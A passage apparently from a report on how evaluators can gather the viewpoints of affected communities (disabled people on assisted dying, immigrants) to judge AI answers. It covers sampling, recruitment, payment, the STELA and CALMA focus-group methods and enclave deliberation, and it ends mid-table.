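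Other organisations have stayed neutral because their members disagree. The MND Association is a charity for people with motor neurone disease, a fatal condition that progressively paralyses the body. Its *Review of policy on assisted dying* (2025) says that the charity reviews its position every two years and remains neutral so that it can support members on both sides. In the YouGov poll of disabled people, 46% thought disability groups should be neutral, 36% that they should support assisted dying and 8% that they should oppose it. Dignity in Dying's *79% of disabled people support a change in the law* concludes that the groups opposing assisted dying are "out of touch" with the people they represent. That poll is 13 years old and preceded the pandemic that changed the minds of Disability Rights UK's trustees.

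### Organisations of disabled people and organisations for them

Any claim about what "disability organisations" think depends on which ones are counted. In its General Comment No. 7 (2018), the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the international disability convention, distinguished two kinds. An organisation *of* disabled people is led and governed by disabled people, who also make up a clear majority of its members. An organisation *for* disabled people provides services to them or advocates on their behalf. The committee warns that an organisation for disabled people may put its own interests ahead of their rights, and tells governments to prioritise organisations of disabled people.

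Box and Chambaere selected charities by their purpose, regardless of who ran them. Their definition includes the British Heart Foundation and Age UK, which many people would not consider disability organisations. The UK DDPO CRDP Coalition, which produced *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill* (2024), is a network of organisations that Deaf and disabled people run and control, including Disability Rights UK, Inclusion London and Disabled People Against Cuts. The coalition says no such organisation in the UK favours legalisation. This is compatible with Box and Chambaere's finding that most disability charities take no position, because the two claims describe different sets of organisations.

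One possible exception is Disabled Activists for Dignity in Dying, a group that disabled people set up and coordinate to campaign for a change in the law. It is also an official arm of Dignity in Dying, which is not a disability organisation. The coalition's claim is wrong if the group counts under the UN committee's test, and that depends on whether the disabled activists or the parent campaign controls it.

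The committee's test identifies organisations that disabled people control, but it doesn't establish that their leaders share the views of other disabled people. The coalition says it promotes the interests of 16.1 million disabled people, nearly all of whom will have had no part in choosing its position. So an evaluator should record who governs an organisation, who can join and how it reached its position, and should not treat that position as a poll result.

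### What organisations add

The Nuffield survey asked people who opposed a change in the law to explain why in their own words. Their most common answers were religious beliefs (22%), a general view that assisted dying is wrong (21%) and the sanctity of life (20%). Only 11% mentioned that others might pressure vulnerable people into it. In Box and Chambaere's analysis, disability organisations argued mainly about the circumstances in which assisted dying would be legalised. Nine said legalisation would be premature, for example because palliative care is often poor, and six said it would lead to direct or indirect coercion.

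A small general sample could easily miss pressure, the reason these organisations stress. About 14% of Nuffield's respondents opposed a change, and 11% of those mentioned pressure, or about 1.5% of the whole sample. Among 60 randomly drawn respondents, roughly the number who answered each question in OvertonBench, there is about a 60% chance that at least one opponent would mention pressure and about a 7% chance that at least three would.

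Survey answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. In the same month, King's College London (2024) asked opponents how important various reasons were, and 72% said the risk of pressure on vulnerable people was very important. Many people evidently accept this reason when they see it but would not have thought to write it down. An organisation that has argued about assisted dying for years will raise it without a prompt.

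Organisations also contribute details that few individuals would know. The UK Deaf and Disabled People's Monitoring Coalition (2025) objected that the government's assessment of the 2025 bill counted savings to health and care budgets. It said that a finance manager at a care home group had messaged colleagues about what they could save through "aggressive promotion" of assisted dying to residents. It also criticised the assessment of the bill's effects on equality for focusing on equal access to assisted dying while ignoring unequal access to palliative care. These objections give an evaluator more than a vague worry that assisted dying "might be abused", because the coalition specified who might gain from the abuse and what the government failed to check.

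Yet the Nuffield survey found similar worries in a general sample. Some respondents, when asked for further reasons against a change, said it would send a message that disabled and elderly lives are less valuable, or that politicians might promote assisted dying to save money. This suggests that a large enough general survey, with a follow-up question, can pick up much of what the organisations say. But about a third of participants had a disability, and the published results don't show whether they were the ones who raised these points.

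Unlike poll respondents, members can hold an organisation to account by arguing against its position or leaving. Inclusion Scotland told the Scottish Parliament in 2015 that disabled people were divided, but that its members had been against assisted dying overall when last consulted. ENIL's *Position Paper on Assisted Dying* (2026), from a European network that campaigns for disabled people to live independently, describes asking respondents which position the network should adopt.

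### What organisations can distort

An organisation usually has to adopt one position, so its briefings leave out the minority view. ENIL found that disagreement can be substantial even within national organisations. An evaluator who reads only the briefings also hears nothing from most of the charities, because they take no position.

Campaigners choose their evidence to persuade, and both disabled people quoted in the coalition's briefing oppose legalisation. One, Nicki Myers, learned in 2017 that she had a terminal condition and did not expect to be alive in 2024. Since then she has supported her children and grandchildren and painted portraits from her bed. She thinks legalisation would be unsafe while health and social care are inadequate. Her account belongs among the viewpoints, but so does that of a terminally ill person who wants the option of an assisted death, which the briefing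 doesn't include.

Colburn (2022), in *Disability‐based arguments against assisted dying laws*, disputes several of the organisations' factual claims. Three reviews of evidence from places where assisted dying is legal found no sign that disabled or other vulnerable people use it disproportionately. The coalition points to Canada, where the national human rights commission has raised concerns about reports of disabled people seeking assisted death because they could not get the support they needed to live. The reviews and these reports can both be right, because disabled people as a group might use assisted dying no more than others while some individuals choose it for lack of care. Colburn accepts that more research on indirect effects would be useful.

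The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò makes a more general objection in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* (2020). People who want to respect a marginalised group often defer to whichever of its members is already in the room. But education, money and connections affect who gets into the room, so the person they defer to may have had a very different life from most of the group. Táíwò uses the term "elite capture" for a group's better-off members taking control of its agenda. The leaders of a national disability organisation can write briefings and meet MPs, but someone in a care home who communicates without speech probably can't, even though an assisted dying law might affect them more.

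The organisations' defenders can reply that excluding disabled leaders would not bring the care home resident into the discussion. Ministers, doctors and well-funded campaigns would still take part, and they know even less about living in a care home. An organisation accountable to its members also has a better claim to speak for others than one individual who happens to be present. Táíwò's remedy is to build institutions that bring more people in, and an organisation that consults its members widely goes some way towards that. The reply works best for organisations that do consult their members, and it gives no reason to assume that their official position is the majority view.

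### The viewpoints this yields

Fortunately, an evaluator who is building a reference viewpoint set doesn't have to decide whether the polls or the organisations speak for disabled people. A viewpoint belongs on the list if disabled people hold it, whether or not most of them do. Shares matter only if the evaluator later weights the viewpoints. The polls and the organisations' documents together suggest at least these twelve:

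| Position | Reason | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| For | Dying people should be able to end their suffering and choose how they die | Nuffield Council on Bioethics |
| For | Refusing disabled people the choice treats them as unable to decide for themselves | Colburn |
| For, with fear of pressure | The choice is worth having, but some people may feel pushed into it | King’s College London |
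| For, but only for the terminally ill | The law should help people who are already dying, and nobody else | Dignity in Dying |
| For in principle, against in practice | No law could regulate it adequately | YouGov |
| Against in principle, for in practice | Other people should be able to have it if they want it | YouGov |
| Against for now | Disabled people need equality and decent care first | The Canary, quoting Inclusion Scotland |
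| Against | Disabled people would feel pressure to stop being a burden | PoliticsHome, quoting Scope |
| Against | It would reinforce the belief that disabled lives are worth less | Hadi |
| Against | Governments and care providers could save money from early deaths | UK Deaf and Disabled People’s Monitoring Coalition |
| Against | Doctors can't predict death reliably, and eligibility would widen | UK DDPO CRDP Coalition |
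| Against | Taking a life is always wrong | Nuffield Council on Bioethics |

The list omits neutrality because, for charities like the MND Association, it is a view about what the organisation should do rather than about the law. Members of a neutral charity still have views about the law, and those views belong on the list.

The viewpoints from YouGov and King's College London come from general samples, so the evaluator should confirm that disabled people hold them too. Some very likely do, because disabled people's support for assisted dying closely matches everyone else's and many of them worry about pressure.

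A count of people for and against would reduce the twelve viewpoints to two, and an AI answer can do the same. Suppose a model writes that supporters value personal choice while opponents fear that vulnerable people will come under pressure. This balanced-sounding answer assigns the fear of pressure to opponents alone. It leaves out the views of a disabled woman who wants the option for herself and worries about what it might do to her neighbour, and of someone who opposes the law today but would support it if social care improved.

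The Nuffield Council holds some of the evidence needed to check and extend this list. Its survey asked 649 disabled people to explain their position in their own words, but the published tables give reasons only for the whole sample. Separating the disabled respondents' answers would show which of these reasons they gave unprompted, and whether they gave any that other people didn't.

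## Finding, recruiting and paying participants

Once evaluators know whose views to collect, they have to find those people, and AI developers have little practice at this. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, surveyed 130 AI practitioners. While 32% said their system affected people who did not use it, only 11% had involved such people in its development. Similarly, 28% said their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved the public. Practitioners who expected their system to affect a group were not significantly more likely to involve that group, though a survey this small could miss a modest difference.

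### How AI projects find people

*RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) examined 37 AI projects that involved outsiders and recorded how each project had found them. The projects ranged from machine translation for African languages to HIV prevention among homeless young people. Many used more than one recruitment method.

| Route | Projects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 22 | Advocacy groups, universities, social services, employers |
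| Advertising and media | 17 | Social media, crowdworking platforms, radio, bus stops |
| Personal networks | 10 | Friends of friends, word of mouth, cold emails |
| Events | 6 | Conferences, village meetings, workshops |

Twenty-four projects involved the system's users, and 23 involved people who supplied or labelled data. Only 14 involved the people the system would make decisions about, who come closest to a directly affected community. One team building a tool for hospital staff left out patients because they were hard to engage and less directly connected to the tool. Researchers started recruitment in 24 projects, and participants started it in five. In another four, researchers and participants were not clearly distinct.

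Twenty of the 37 projects did not document how they found every group involved. A reader of such a study can't tell whether a missing view is rare or the researchers never met anyone likely to hold it. Kim and colleagues recommend recording recruitment failures and refusals too, since these show which communities stay away. An evaluator could add them to the decision record.

The researchers also interviewed five people who had worked on such projects, all of whom relied heavily on personal contacts. Cold approaches had mixed results. A colleague of one interviewee emailed dozens of local nonprofits, but no collaborations followed. Another interviewee said that an unexpected offer of payment can come across as "weird marketing research". An organisation that already has a community's trust can introduce the researchers and help with logistics, and one good contact can lead to others. One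 interviewee worked with a group that organised community organisations and, through it, reached many local ones.

Relationships also affected what happened after recruitment. At one nonprofit, the chief executive was enthusiastic at first, but the collaboration broke down just before the algorithm was due to go into use. The researcher thought the nonprofit should have attended far more meetings, including the technical ones. Another project benefited from a senior researcher's long-standing contact with someone who knew the nonprofit world well. The nonprofit in that project chose not to use the algorithm day to day, but the research helped with its administration and services to its community.

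These accounts make it plausible that outcomes depend on relationships, but they are five researchers' own judgements. Kim and colleagues selected the interviewees partly through their own networks and spoke to nobody from the partner organisations. The successes that interviewees credited to personal contacts were academic.

Recruiting through contacts also narrows the sample. One interviewee made cold calls because otherwise "you're just talking to the same people with the same interests". Kim and colleagues cite earlier interviews by Kallina and Singh (2024), in which 70% of practitioners said their samples were not inclusive. Some groups were hard to identify or contact and had little incentive to take part. Another of the five interviewees had left out a relevant group because including it could have added years to the study, partly because of the ethics approval needed. In hindsight,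 this researcher thought even a small, biased sample of the group would have been better than none.

### Listing viewpoints and counting them

A small, biased sample can add viewpoints to a list, but it can't show how common they are, so whether it is better than no sample depends on its purpose.

As a made-up example, suppose refused asylum seekers make up 5% of a country's migrants, and half of them hold a view that no other migrant holds. An evaluator who can afford 40 interviews has about a 64% chance of hearing that view at least once if they choose 40 migrants at random. They could instead use purposive sampling, which means choosing participants for a relevant characteristic or experience. If they reserve eight of the 40 places for refused asylum seekers, the chance rises to over 99%.

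The purposive sample is much worse at measuring how common the view is, though. About four of its 40 participants (10%) will hold it, compared with 2.5% of all migrants. Weighting can correct this if the evaluator knows that refused asylum seekers are 5% of migrants and drew the eight in the sample at random from among them. If all eight came from one lawyer's client list, weighting won't help, because nobody knows how those clients differ from other refused asylum seekers.

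Estimating how common a view is also takes more people than finding out that it exists. If 30% of a community holds a view, a random sample of 30 members will almost certainly reveal it, but will only narrow its share to between about 14% and 46%. Getting the margin of error down to five points takes about 320 people.

An evaluator can calculate unweighted coverage from a purposive sample because it requires only a list of viewpoints. A score that weights each viewpoint by its popularity, like the alternative score in OvertonBench, also requires the share of people who hold each one. The evaluator can estimate these shares by asking a second, random sample which viewpoints on the finished list they hold.

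### Six routes to a community

| Route | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses | What it can estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial panel | People who do online surveys for money | People who are offline or don't speak the panel's language | Viewpoints; shares only among people like its members |
| Community organisation | Members, clients and their contacts | People who distrust it or have never heard of it | Viewpoints |
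| Snowball referral | Acquaintances of the first participants | Isolated people and other social circles | Viewpoints |
| Respondent-driven sampling | A hidden group whose members know one another | People with no ties to the rest of the group | Shares, under strong assumptions |
| Sampling by time and place | People who visit known meeting places | People who stay at home or avoid crowds | Shares among visitors |
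| Oversampling in a probability survey | Most people with an address or phone | People in institutions or without a stable home, and those who refuse | Shares, with a margin of error |

A commercial panel is quick, but it may have no filter for the group an evaluator wants. Kallina and colleagues recruited 99 of their 130 respondents on Prolific, which OvertonBench also used. They could not filter for AI practitioners, so they filtered for related skills such as coding and then asked about AI experience. An evaluator looking for refused asylum seekers would probably have to do something similar. Payment gives people a reason to claim an experience they haven't had, so the screening questions shouldn't reveal which answer qualifies.

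Researchers can reach a community through a gatekeeper, which may be a person or a community organisation. A gatekeeper can vouch for the researchers, but it also decides whom to invite and may pass over members who disagree with its official position. Using several gatekeepers with different positions reduces this risk, as does asking each one to send the invitation to everyone on its mailing list.

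In snowball referral, the evaluator recruits a few participants and asks them to suggest others. This can reach people who are not on any list, such as live-in carers who know one another from the park. But friends tend to be alike, and a sociable participant can fill the sample with people from one social circle. The evaluator can limit this by starting with several unconnected people and taking only one or two referrals from each.

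Respondent-driven sampling, which the sociologist Douglas Heckathorn developed in the 1990s, uses referrals to estimate what share of a group has a given trait or view. Researchers interview and pay a few initial participants and give each a fixed number of coupons, often three, to pass on to others in the group. Anyone who brings in a coupon can take part for the same payment and receive coupons of their own. The person who passed it on earns a further payment. Code numbers on the coupons link recruiters to recruits, so the researchers don't need names, and they learn nothing about anyone who throws a coupon away.

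People with many acquaintances are more likely to receive a coupon. To correct for this, researchers ask each participant how many members of the group they know, and give more weight to those who know few. If S is the sample, V is the set of participants who hold a given view, and dᵢ is the number of members whom participant i knows, the estimated share is

$$\hat{p}=\frac{\sum_{i\in V}1/d_i}{\sum_{i\in S}1/d_i}$$

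In a hypothetical sample of 100 undocumented workers, 60 people each know 30 other members of the community, and 12 of those 60 hold a given view. The other 40 each know ten members, and 20 of those 40 hold the view. The raw share is 32%. Weighting each person by one divided by the number of members they know gives (12/30 + 20/10) / (60/30 + 40/10) = 2.4/6, or 40%. The weighted share is higher because the view is more common among people whom recruitment coupons rarely reach.

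The estimate depends on participants counting their acquaintances accurately and passing coupons on roughly at random. The network also has to connect the whole group. If Brazilian and Chinese workers don't know each other, coupons that start among the Brazilian workers will never reach the Chinese workers. And because recruits tend to resemble their recruiters, the estimate is usually less precise than one from a random sample of the same size.

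Sampling by time and place suits groups that gather. Researchers list when and where people meet, such as a day-labour pick-up point at dawn or a church service in Portuguese. They visit a random selection of these slots and approach, say, every fifth person. People who attend weekly are more likely to be sampled than those who come once a month, so researchers weight the responses to correct for attendance. Migrants who fear arrest might stop going to church if they see a stranger counting people outside.

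### How KFF samples immigrants

Oversampling means recruiting more people from a small group than its share of the population would supply, then giving each person's answers less weight. KFF's surveys of immigrants show what this takes when a group is dispersed, speaks many languages and includes people who are afraid. Before its 2023 survey with the *Los Angeles Times*, KFF consulted experts in surveying immigrants and compared four types of sample in a pilot with 1,089 immigrants. The main survey drew respondents from three sources, and the 2025 survey with the *New York Times* added two standing panels.

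| Source of respondents | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Random postal addresses | 2,661 | 646 |
| Random prepaid mobile numbers | 565 | 233 |
| Numbers from earlier random phone surveys | 132 | 71 |
| Panel of the general public | – | 377 |
| Panel of immigrants | – | 478 |
| Total | 3,358 | 1,805 |

For the address sample, KFF sorted neighbourhoods by how many immigrants lived there and where they came from, and drew extra addresses from those with many immigrants. It also used commercial data that flagged homes where foreign-born adults might live, but kept unflagged homes in the sample. Sampling only flagged homes would have missed immigrants living in homes the data failed to flag.

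KFF then weighted the responses to correct for the extra addresses. If a survey draws homes in one kind of neighbourhood at three times the normal rate, each respondent there counts for a third as much. It also adjusted the sample to match census figures on characteristics such as age, education and citizenship, separately for 11 groups of countries.

In KFF's 2023 survey, people could answer online, by phone or on paper, in any of ten languages. The first letter gave instructions in all ten, and later mailings used the language the household probably spoke. KFF tested the questions through interviews in every language, and 923 people answered in a language other than English. Offering a language doesn't guarantee responses in it. KFF offered the 2025 survey in Haitian Creole, but apparently nobody answered in it, since the published counts for the other five languages add up to all 1,805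 respondents.

KFF filled some of these gaps with purposive sampling. It held 13 focus groups of five to eight people, including one for Haitian immigrants in the Miami area. The first six helped shape the 2023 questionnaire, and KFF used the groups partly to learn about immigrants who were few in the survey sample. An evaluator could likewise use focus groups to find viewpoints and a survey to measure how common they are.

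The sample remains weakest for undocumented immigrants. The number of likely undocumented respondents fell from 372 in 2023 to 151 in 2025, a steeper drop than in the total sample, perhaps because of fear or the new mix of sources. Weighting can't resolve this because, as KFF notes, census data do not directly show who is in the country lawfully. If the most frightened people refuse to answer, comparing the sample with the census won't reveal their absence.

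Few evaluators could afford to build such a sample from scratch, but an existing panel makes later surveys easier. KFF recruited its immigrant panel through random addresses and phone numbers, then surveyed 511 members in March and April 2025 without recruiting new people. Panel members have agreed to repeated contact, so people who fear being identified are probably underrepresented.

### What taking part costs and what it pays

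Park (2022) argues in *Making AI Inclusive*, a white paper for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, that all participation is a form of labour that deserves recognition. It also burdens some people in ways besides taking their time.

For an undocumented migrant, the main risk of taking part is legal exposure. In KFF's 2025 survey, 14% of immigrant parents said that a child of theirs had missed or delayed health care in the past year because of worries about immigration status. Parents who put off a doctor's appointment over such worries are unlikely to discuss deportation policy with a stranger. An evaluator can reduce the danger by not asking for names, not keeping recordings, and explaining beforehand what a court could demand. Payment can also identify participants. KFF posted cheques to people it interviewed by phone, which requires a name and an address, while an electronic gift card can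 require less.

Questions can also cause distress. A question about assisted dying may remind a disabled person of a time when a doctor or relative suggested their life was not worth living. An asylum seeker may already have had to recount an assault to officials many times. But an evaluator collecting viewpoints needs only a position and a reason, so participants can decide how much of their story to tell. They should be able to stop without losing their payment.

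Small communities receive repeated requests from researchers. Kim and colleagues cite a guidebook called *Why Am I Always Being Researched?* An interviewee in their study said that academics inherit whatever their university has already done to a community, and recommended checking whether a group has the capacity to take part before asking it to. If another team has already collected suitable views, an evaluator can ask permission to reuse them instead of collecting new ones.

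Speakers at a market-research conference called inaccessible survey design a continuing problem, according to Research Live's *Where is the research industry still falling short on inclusion?* In OvertonBench, each participant read 24 AI answers and voted on at least 30 statements. A task like this could exclude someone with a learning disability, someone who reads English slowly, or a blind person whose screen reader can't operate the rating scale. Kim and colleagues found that some projects had widened access with online participation and flexible scheduling. An evaluator could also offer an interpreter, read the answers aloud, or spread the task over several days.

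Documented payments vary widely.

| Task | Participants | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| KFF focus group, 90 minutes to two hours | Immigrants | $150–$175 |
| Kim and colleagues' interview, one hour | AI researchers | $50 gift card |
| KFF survey, 2023 | Immigrants | $10–$25 |
| KFF survey, 2025 | Immigrants | $10–$20 |
| Kallina and colleagues' survey, median 22 minutes | AI practitioners | Based on the local living wage |

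KFF paid its focus group participants roughly $75 to $117 an hour, more than the AI researchers received for discussing recruitment. Paying thirty people on the same terms would cost an evaluator $4,500 to $5,250, before interpreters, recruitment and staff. The partner organisation's time also costs money, as one of Kim and colleagues' interviewees stressed.

Pay also affects who takes part. In 2023, KFF doubled its $10 payment for households that had not answered within two weeks, to bring in more people from under-represented groups. A living wage for 22 minutes won't cover a replacement carer or a long taxi ride, so an evaluator should pay for these separately. Participants need to know before they accept that, in some countries, extra income can reduce a disabled person's benefits or breach a migrant's visa conditions.

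### Inferring norms from online behaviour

Because recruitment is this difficult, researchers may prefer to use what people have already written. In *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, Gerard and Volkova (2026) train a language model to respond in ways that an online community would accept, without asking its members anything. Their method relies on which posts members have already replied to, voted for or shared, and which they have ignored or removed.

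Software first converts each past response into a list of numbers, so that similar texts lie close together. Given a new question, the method finds the 150 most similar earlier discussions and measures how densely their responses cluster around a candidate answer. It scores the answer as more acceptable when the cluster is denser. Pairs of higher- and lower-density answers then replace human ratings as training examples.

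Gerard and Volkova tested the density measure on seven Reddit forums by using it to predict which of two responses members had voted for. Its accuracy ranged from 57% to 72%, compared with 50% for random guessing and 65% to 80% for a model trained on human preferences. It was 61% accurate on r/changemyview, where people debate contested opinions. Accuracy tended to be lower where voters agreed less strongly, which is a drawback for studying disagreement.

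They then applied the method to eating-disorder support communities and Russian-language groups discussing a conflict. There is good reason not to ask people to rate answers about eating disorders, because doing so could retraumatise them. Language models acting as judges preferred the method's answers to those of a model trained directly on the community's posts in 54% to 58% of comparisons, according to the results table. (For Reddit, the text gives 58.8% and the table gives 53.8%.) Domain experts checked the judges on 200 examples. This is a modest improvement in how well answers fit the community, and it doesn't show that they include the members' different viewpoints.

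Density is close to the opposite of what an evaluator needs for viewpoint coverage. A rare view has few similar responses around it, so the method will tend to rate it as less acceptable. A list of viewpoints should include any view that community members hold, even if few posts express it.

Gerard and Volkova warn that the method learns from "those who remain". People who only read or who have left add nothing to the density. Someone who quit an eating-disorder forum because its advice made them worse may have the objection that an AI answer should mention. Moderators and the most active members strongly influence what counts as acceptable.

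Old posts can still suggest viewpoints, which an evaluator can ask current and former members to confirm or correct. Gerard and Volkova say that consultation should come before anyone deploys the method in sensitive communities such as mental health forums, so evaluators still need to recruit people.

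## Discussing model answers in groups and listing the viewpoints

Most people can react to an answer in front of them, even if they have never asked a chatbot about immigration and may find it hard to say what a good answer would contain. An evaluator can show participants some model answers, ask what is wrong or missing, and list the viewpoints that come up in the discussion. The best-documented procedure is *STELA*, which Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) developed at Google DeepMind. They ran it between December 2022 and March 2023 with people from four groups that have faced discrimination in the United States: women, Latino people, African Americans and Southeast Asians. They wanted rules for chatbots rather than a list of viewpoints, but many of the steps are the same.

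### How STELA worked

The researchers first produced conversations for the groups to discuss. For each community, they hired four experts on abuse directed at it, such as journalists, academics and civil rights lawyers. The experts listed themes and examples of hostile language. One theme was the portrayal of Latino people as "illegals". The researchers then had Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model of the time, write both sides of conversations in which a user steers a chatbot into a bad answer on one of these themes.

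This produced hundreds of conversations per theme, which the researchers read in random order until they found at least one they could use. They wanted borderline cases, because grossly offensive answers would have upset participants needlessly and harmless ones would have given them little to discuss. In one chosen conversation, a user from rural Southeast Asia asks about scholarships for a computer science PhD at Berkeley. The chatbot first replies that the user would probably qualify. When the user mentions having worked as a software engineer for five years, it replies that they are "no longer considered underprivileged".

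An outside company recruited 44 people by purposive sampling, nine to 12 from each community. All spoke fluent English, and each received $150 for about two hours. Before meeting, they spent around half an hour reading six to nine conversations, rating the appropriateness of the chatbot's answers from 1 to 7, and writing down their reasons.

Each community had two focus groups of four to six people. In a 90-minute video call, a professional moderator took the group through the same conversations. After discussing each one, participants rated it again without seeing one another's scores. The moderator also asked each community's first group which themes were missing, and the researchers used the replies when choosing conversations for the second group.

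Two of the researchers took notes and analysed them separately, along with the transcripts. They sorted remarks into approval of an answer, objections to it, suggestions for a better one, and comments on the session itself. They then turned the objections and suggestions into provisional rules. For example, the objection that an answer "came off as judgmental and mean" became the rule that a chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user. They kept rules that only one researcher had noticed. They then merged similar rules from different groups, which left 38.

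Finally, four experts compared the rules with what participants had said and commented on how clear and accurate the rules were. A second review covered possible conflicts with human rights, the law and good safety practice, but the researchers left its suggestions out of the published rules. The participants did not check the rules.

### STELA's rules and the developers' rules

Bergman and colleagues compared STELA's 38 rules with three published sets: 57 for Anthropic's Claude, 23 for DeepMind's research chatbot Sparrow, and 11 for Meta's Llama 2. They sorted the rules into ten categories. Some rules fit more than one category, so STELA's 38 rules received 47 labels, and the percentages below are shares of all the category labels.

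| Category | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 21.3% | 0% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Helpful | 19.1% | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Humble (admits uncertainty, avoids assumptions) | 12.8% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Factual | 10.6% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 6.7% |
| Harmless | 10.6% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Honest about being an AI and what it can do | 10.6% | 15.9% | 20.8% | 0% |
| Respects human rights | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 13.3% |

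The table records what developers wrote in 2022 and 2023, and all of these models are now long out of date. Even for that period, it doesn't show that marginalised communities cared more about impartiality and less about harm than other people did. The researchers had removed the most offensive conversations, so participants had less reason to ask for rules against that kind of content. A group that had read instructions for building a weapon would probably have produced more rules about harm.

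STELA also had no focus groups drawn from the general population. Bergman and colleagues suggest that people whose experiences are often dismissed may particularly want a chatbot to be fair and careful, though they call this conjecture. But any group of Americans might have asked for impartiality, and the difference may be between the public and AI developers. An evaluator could test this by showing the same conversations to a sample of the general population.

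The differences between the four communities are too small to interpret. Impartiality accounted for 23.8% of the labels on the Latino groups' rules and 14.3% of those on the women's groups' rules, but these percentages represent only five labels and three labels. A few rules came from only one community. For example, the Latino participants wanted chatbots to avoid calling undocumented immigrants "illegal aliens". Even this rule may partly reflect the researchers' choice of material, since the experts had already supplied the theme of "illegals".

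The participants' own remarks are better evidence that experience adds something. In one conversation, the shortage of African Americans in tech was attributed to unequal access to computers and the internet, which was in turn put down to "socio-economic factors". A participant called this "partly correct" but said it ignored the fact that state administrations "don't provide the same services to black schools". That remark is a viewpoint about who is responsible. STELA's rules on helpfulness call for context and useful extra information, which a chatbot could supply without mentioning schools. An evaluator who wants to measure coverage should keep the remark, because the rules don't include the viewpoint it expressed.

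With nine to 12 people per community, STELA was likely to find common views but could easily miss rare ones. If participants were a random sample and voiced every view they held, a group would have a 96% to 99% chance of including a view that 30% of the community holds. For a view that 10% holds, the chance drops to between 61% and 72%. The real chances were lower, because each person had at most about four minutes to talk about each conversation. Bergman and colleagues don't claim that their list is complete. Discussions with 44 people can establish that a concern exists, but if the resulting rules don't mention human rights, that isn't evidence that these communities don't care about human rights.

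### Letting participants choose what to judge

Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *CALMA*, worry that when researchers choose the material and themes, as they did in STELA, they steer participants. In their procedure, participants decide which qualities matter in an answer. The test case was a history tutor for secondary-school students in India. Participants chatted with the model about topics of their own choosing, then labelled the values they saw in its answers. Their labels for one answer about the origins of Thanksgiving ranged from "factual" and "dry" to "racially biased" and "American viewpoint".

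The participants then met as a group. Each person proposed and defined three qualities, and everyone looked at a map that placed similar labels close together. The group agreed on a final list with definitions and examples, and then each person separately rated how far they agreed with the definitions. Participants therefore checked the results themselves, a job STELA had given to experts.

The test was very small, with 11 American students at MIT and 15 professionals from India. Only six of the students and 12 of the professionals took part in the discussions. Men were overrepresented in both groups. Soni and colleagues say that the results don't represent any community's preferences, and they recommend involving teachers and students in future. The test shows that people can carry out the procedure, but reveals little about what the people affected by a history tutor would want from one.

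Both groups complained of "bias", but the Indian participants mostly meant religious and colonial bias, while the MIT students were more concerned with race and cultural framing. An evaluator who listed "bias" as a single viewpoint would lose this difference.

CALMA's lists also leave out people's positions. The MIT group chose "cultural context" as a quality, but two people who agree that context matters can still want opposite things said about the British Empire. One participant noticed a quality in an answer only because of their own position on it, and so found it hard to set politics aside. An evaluator measuring coverage needs to ask people what positions they hold.

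### Should affected people meet alone?

Political scientists use the term "enclave deliberation" for discussion among people who have something important in common. *Deliberative democracy and inequality* (Karpowitz, Raphael and Hammond, 2009) makes a qualified case for it. In mixed groups, people with more education and higher status tend to speak more, and others may stay quiet. For instance, a migrant care worker might not describe how her employer treats her if other employers are in the room.

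The main objection is that enclaves can polarise, with members ending up further in the direction they already leaned. This can happen because they hear mostly arguments for their own side or want the others' approval. Polarisation does limited damage to an unweighted list, which doesn't count how many people hold each view. The greater danger for an evaluator is that someone with an unpopular view keeps quiet about it. Collecting written answers before the meeting, as in STELA, protects against this. Comparing private ratings from before and after the discussion shows whether the group has shifted.

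The level of risk depends on what the group's members have in common. Karpowitz and colleagues distinguish people who already agree about an issue, people who occupy the same position in relation to it (such as employers who depend on immigrant workers), and people who share an identity, such as Mexican Americans. Laboratory experiments on polarisation typically use people who already agree. Members of a directly affected community share a position but may disagree as much as anyone else. However, groups are more likely to polarise when their members are thinking about an identity they share. STELA recruited people by identity and showed them conversations about their own community, so polarisation was a risk worth watching for in its groups.

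Karpowitz and colleagues tested the idea in Silicon Valley in 2006, when local governments were planning a wireless broadband network. They assembled a panel of 12 people from groups with little home internet access, including poor, elderly and disabled people. They excluded anyone who worked for or belonged to an organisation that had taken a public position. Over three weekends, the panel read a briefing, questioned experts and agreed on recommendations.

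After the first weekend, most members saw no important disagreements among themselves, but by the end all 12 could name at least one. They argued for a long time about whether poor households should get free broadband. Some members, who were poor themselves, thought people wouldn't value a free service, or feared that it would be worse than the paid one. A determined minority considered free access essential. The panel eventually recommended a "free or discounted tier" with the same speed, privacy and security as the full-price service.

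Someone who read only that recommendation would not learn why poor people might oppose free broadband. An evaluator should therefore take viewpoints from the discussion itself and does not need to ask for a consensus.

This was a single panel that the researchers organised themselves, with a skilled facilitator and a balanced briefing. Experiments suggest that the way a discussion is run affects whether the group polarises. *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (2019) sorted people by their attitude to a linguistic minority and put them in like-minded groups, some with rules for fair discussion and some without. Only the groups without rules polarised.

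In *Deliberation and Polarization*, 216 people divided real money between themselves and a local refugee organisation. Discussion made their decisions more moderate, contrary to the predictions of enclave theories, although sharing money is a different task from debating a policy. Screening out people who are prone to polarise would probably not work. *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?* (Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2017) found that participants in a Finnish experiment on immigration who became more extreme had similar social and psychological profiles to those who became more moderate.

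The evidence favours having affected people write down their views, then meet among themselves with a moderator and clear rules. If one side is heavily outnumbered, such as disabled opponents of assisted dying in a group of supporters, it may need its own session. A mixed meeting can follow. *Affinity Groups, Enclave Deliberation, and Equity* (Abdullah, Karpowitz and Raphael, 2016) describes several ways to combine enclaves with discussion among a more representative group. Mixed meetings are useful to an evaluator because outsiders ask questions. Care workers who all know how their visas work may never explain it to one another, and the explanation may contain the reason that an AI answer left out.

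### From transcript to list

Suppose five migrant care workers read a model's answer to the question "Should a care worker's visa tie them to one employer?" and then discuss it. The evaluator first splits their remarks into a table with one claim per row, then separates each position from the reason given for it.

| Speaker | Remark | Position | Reason |
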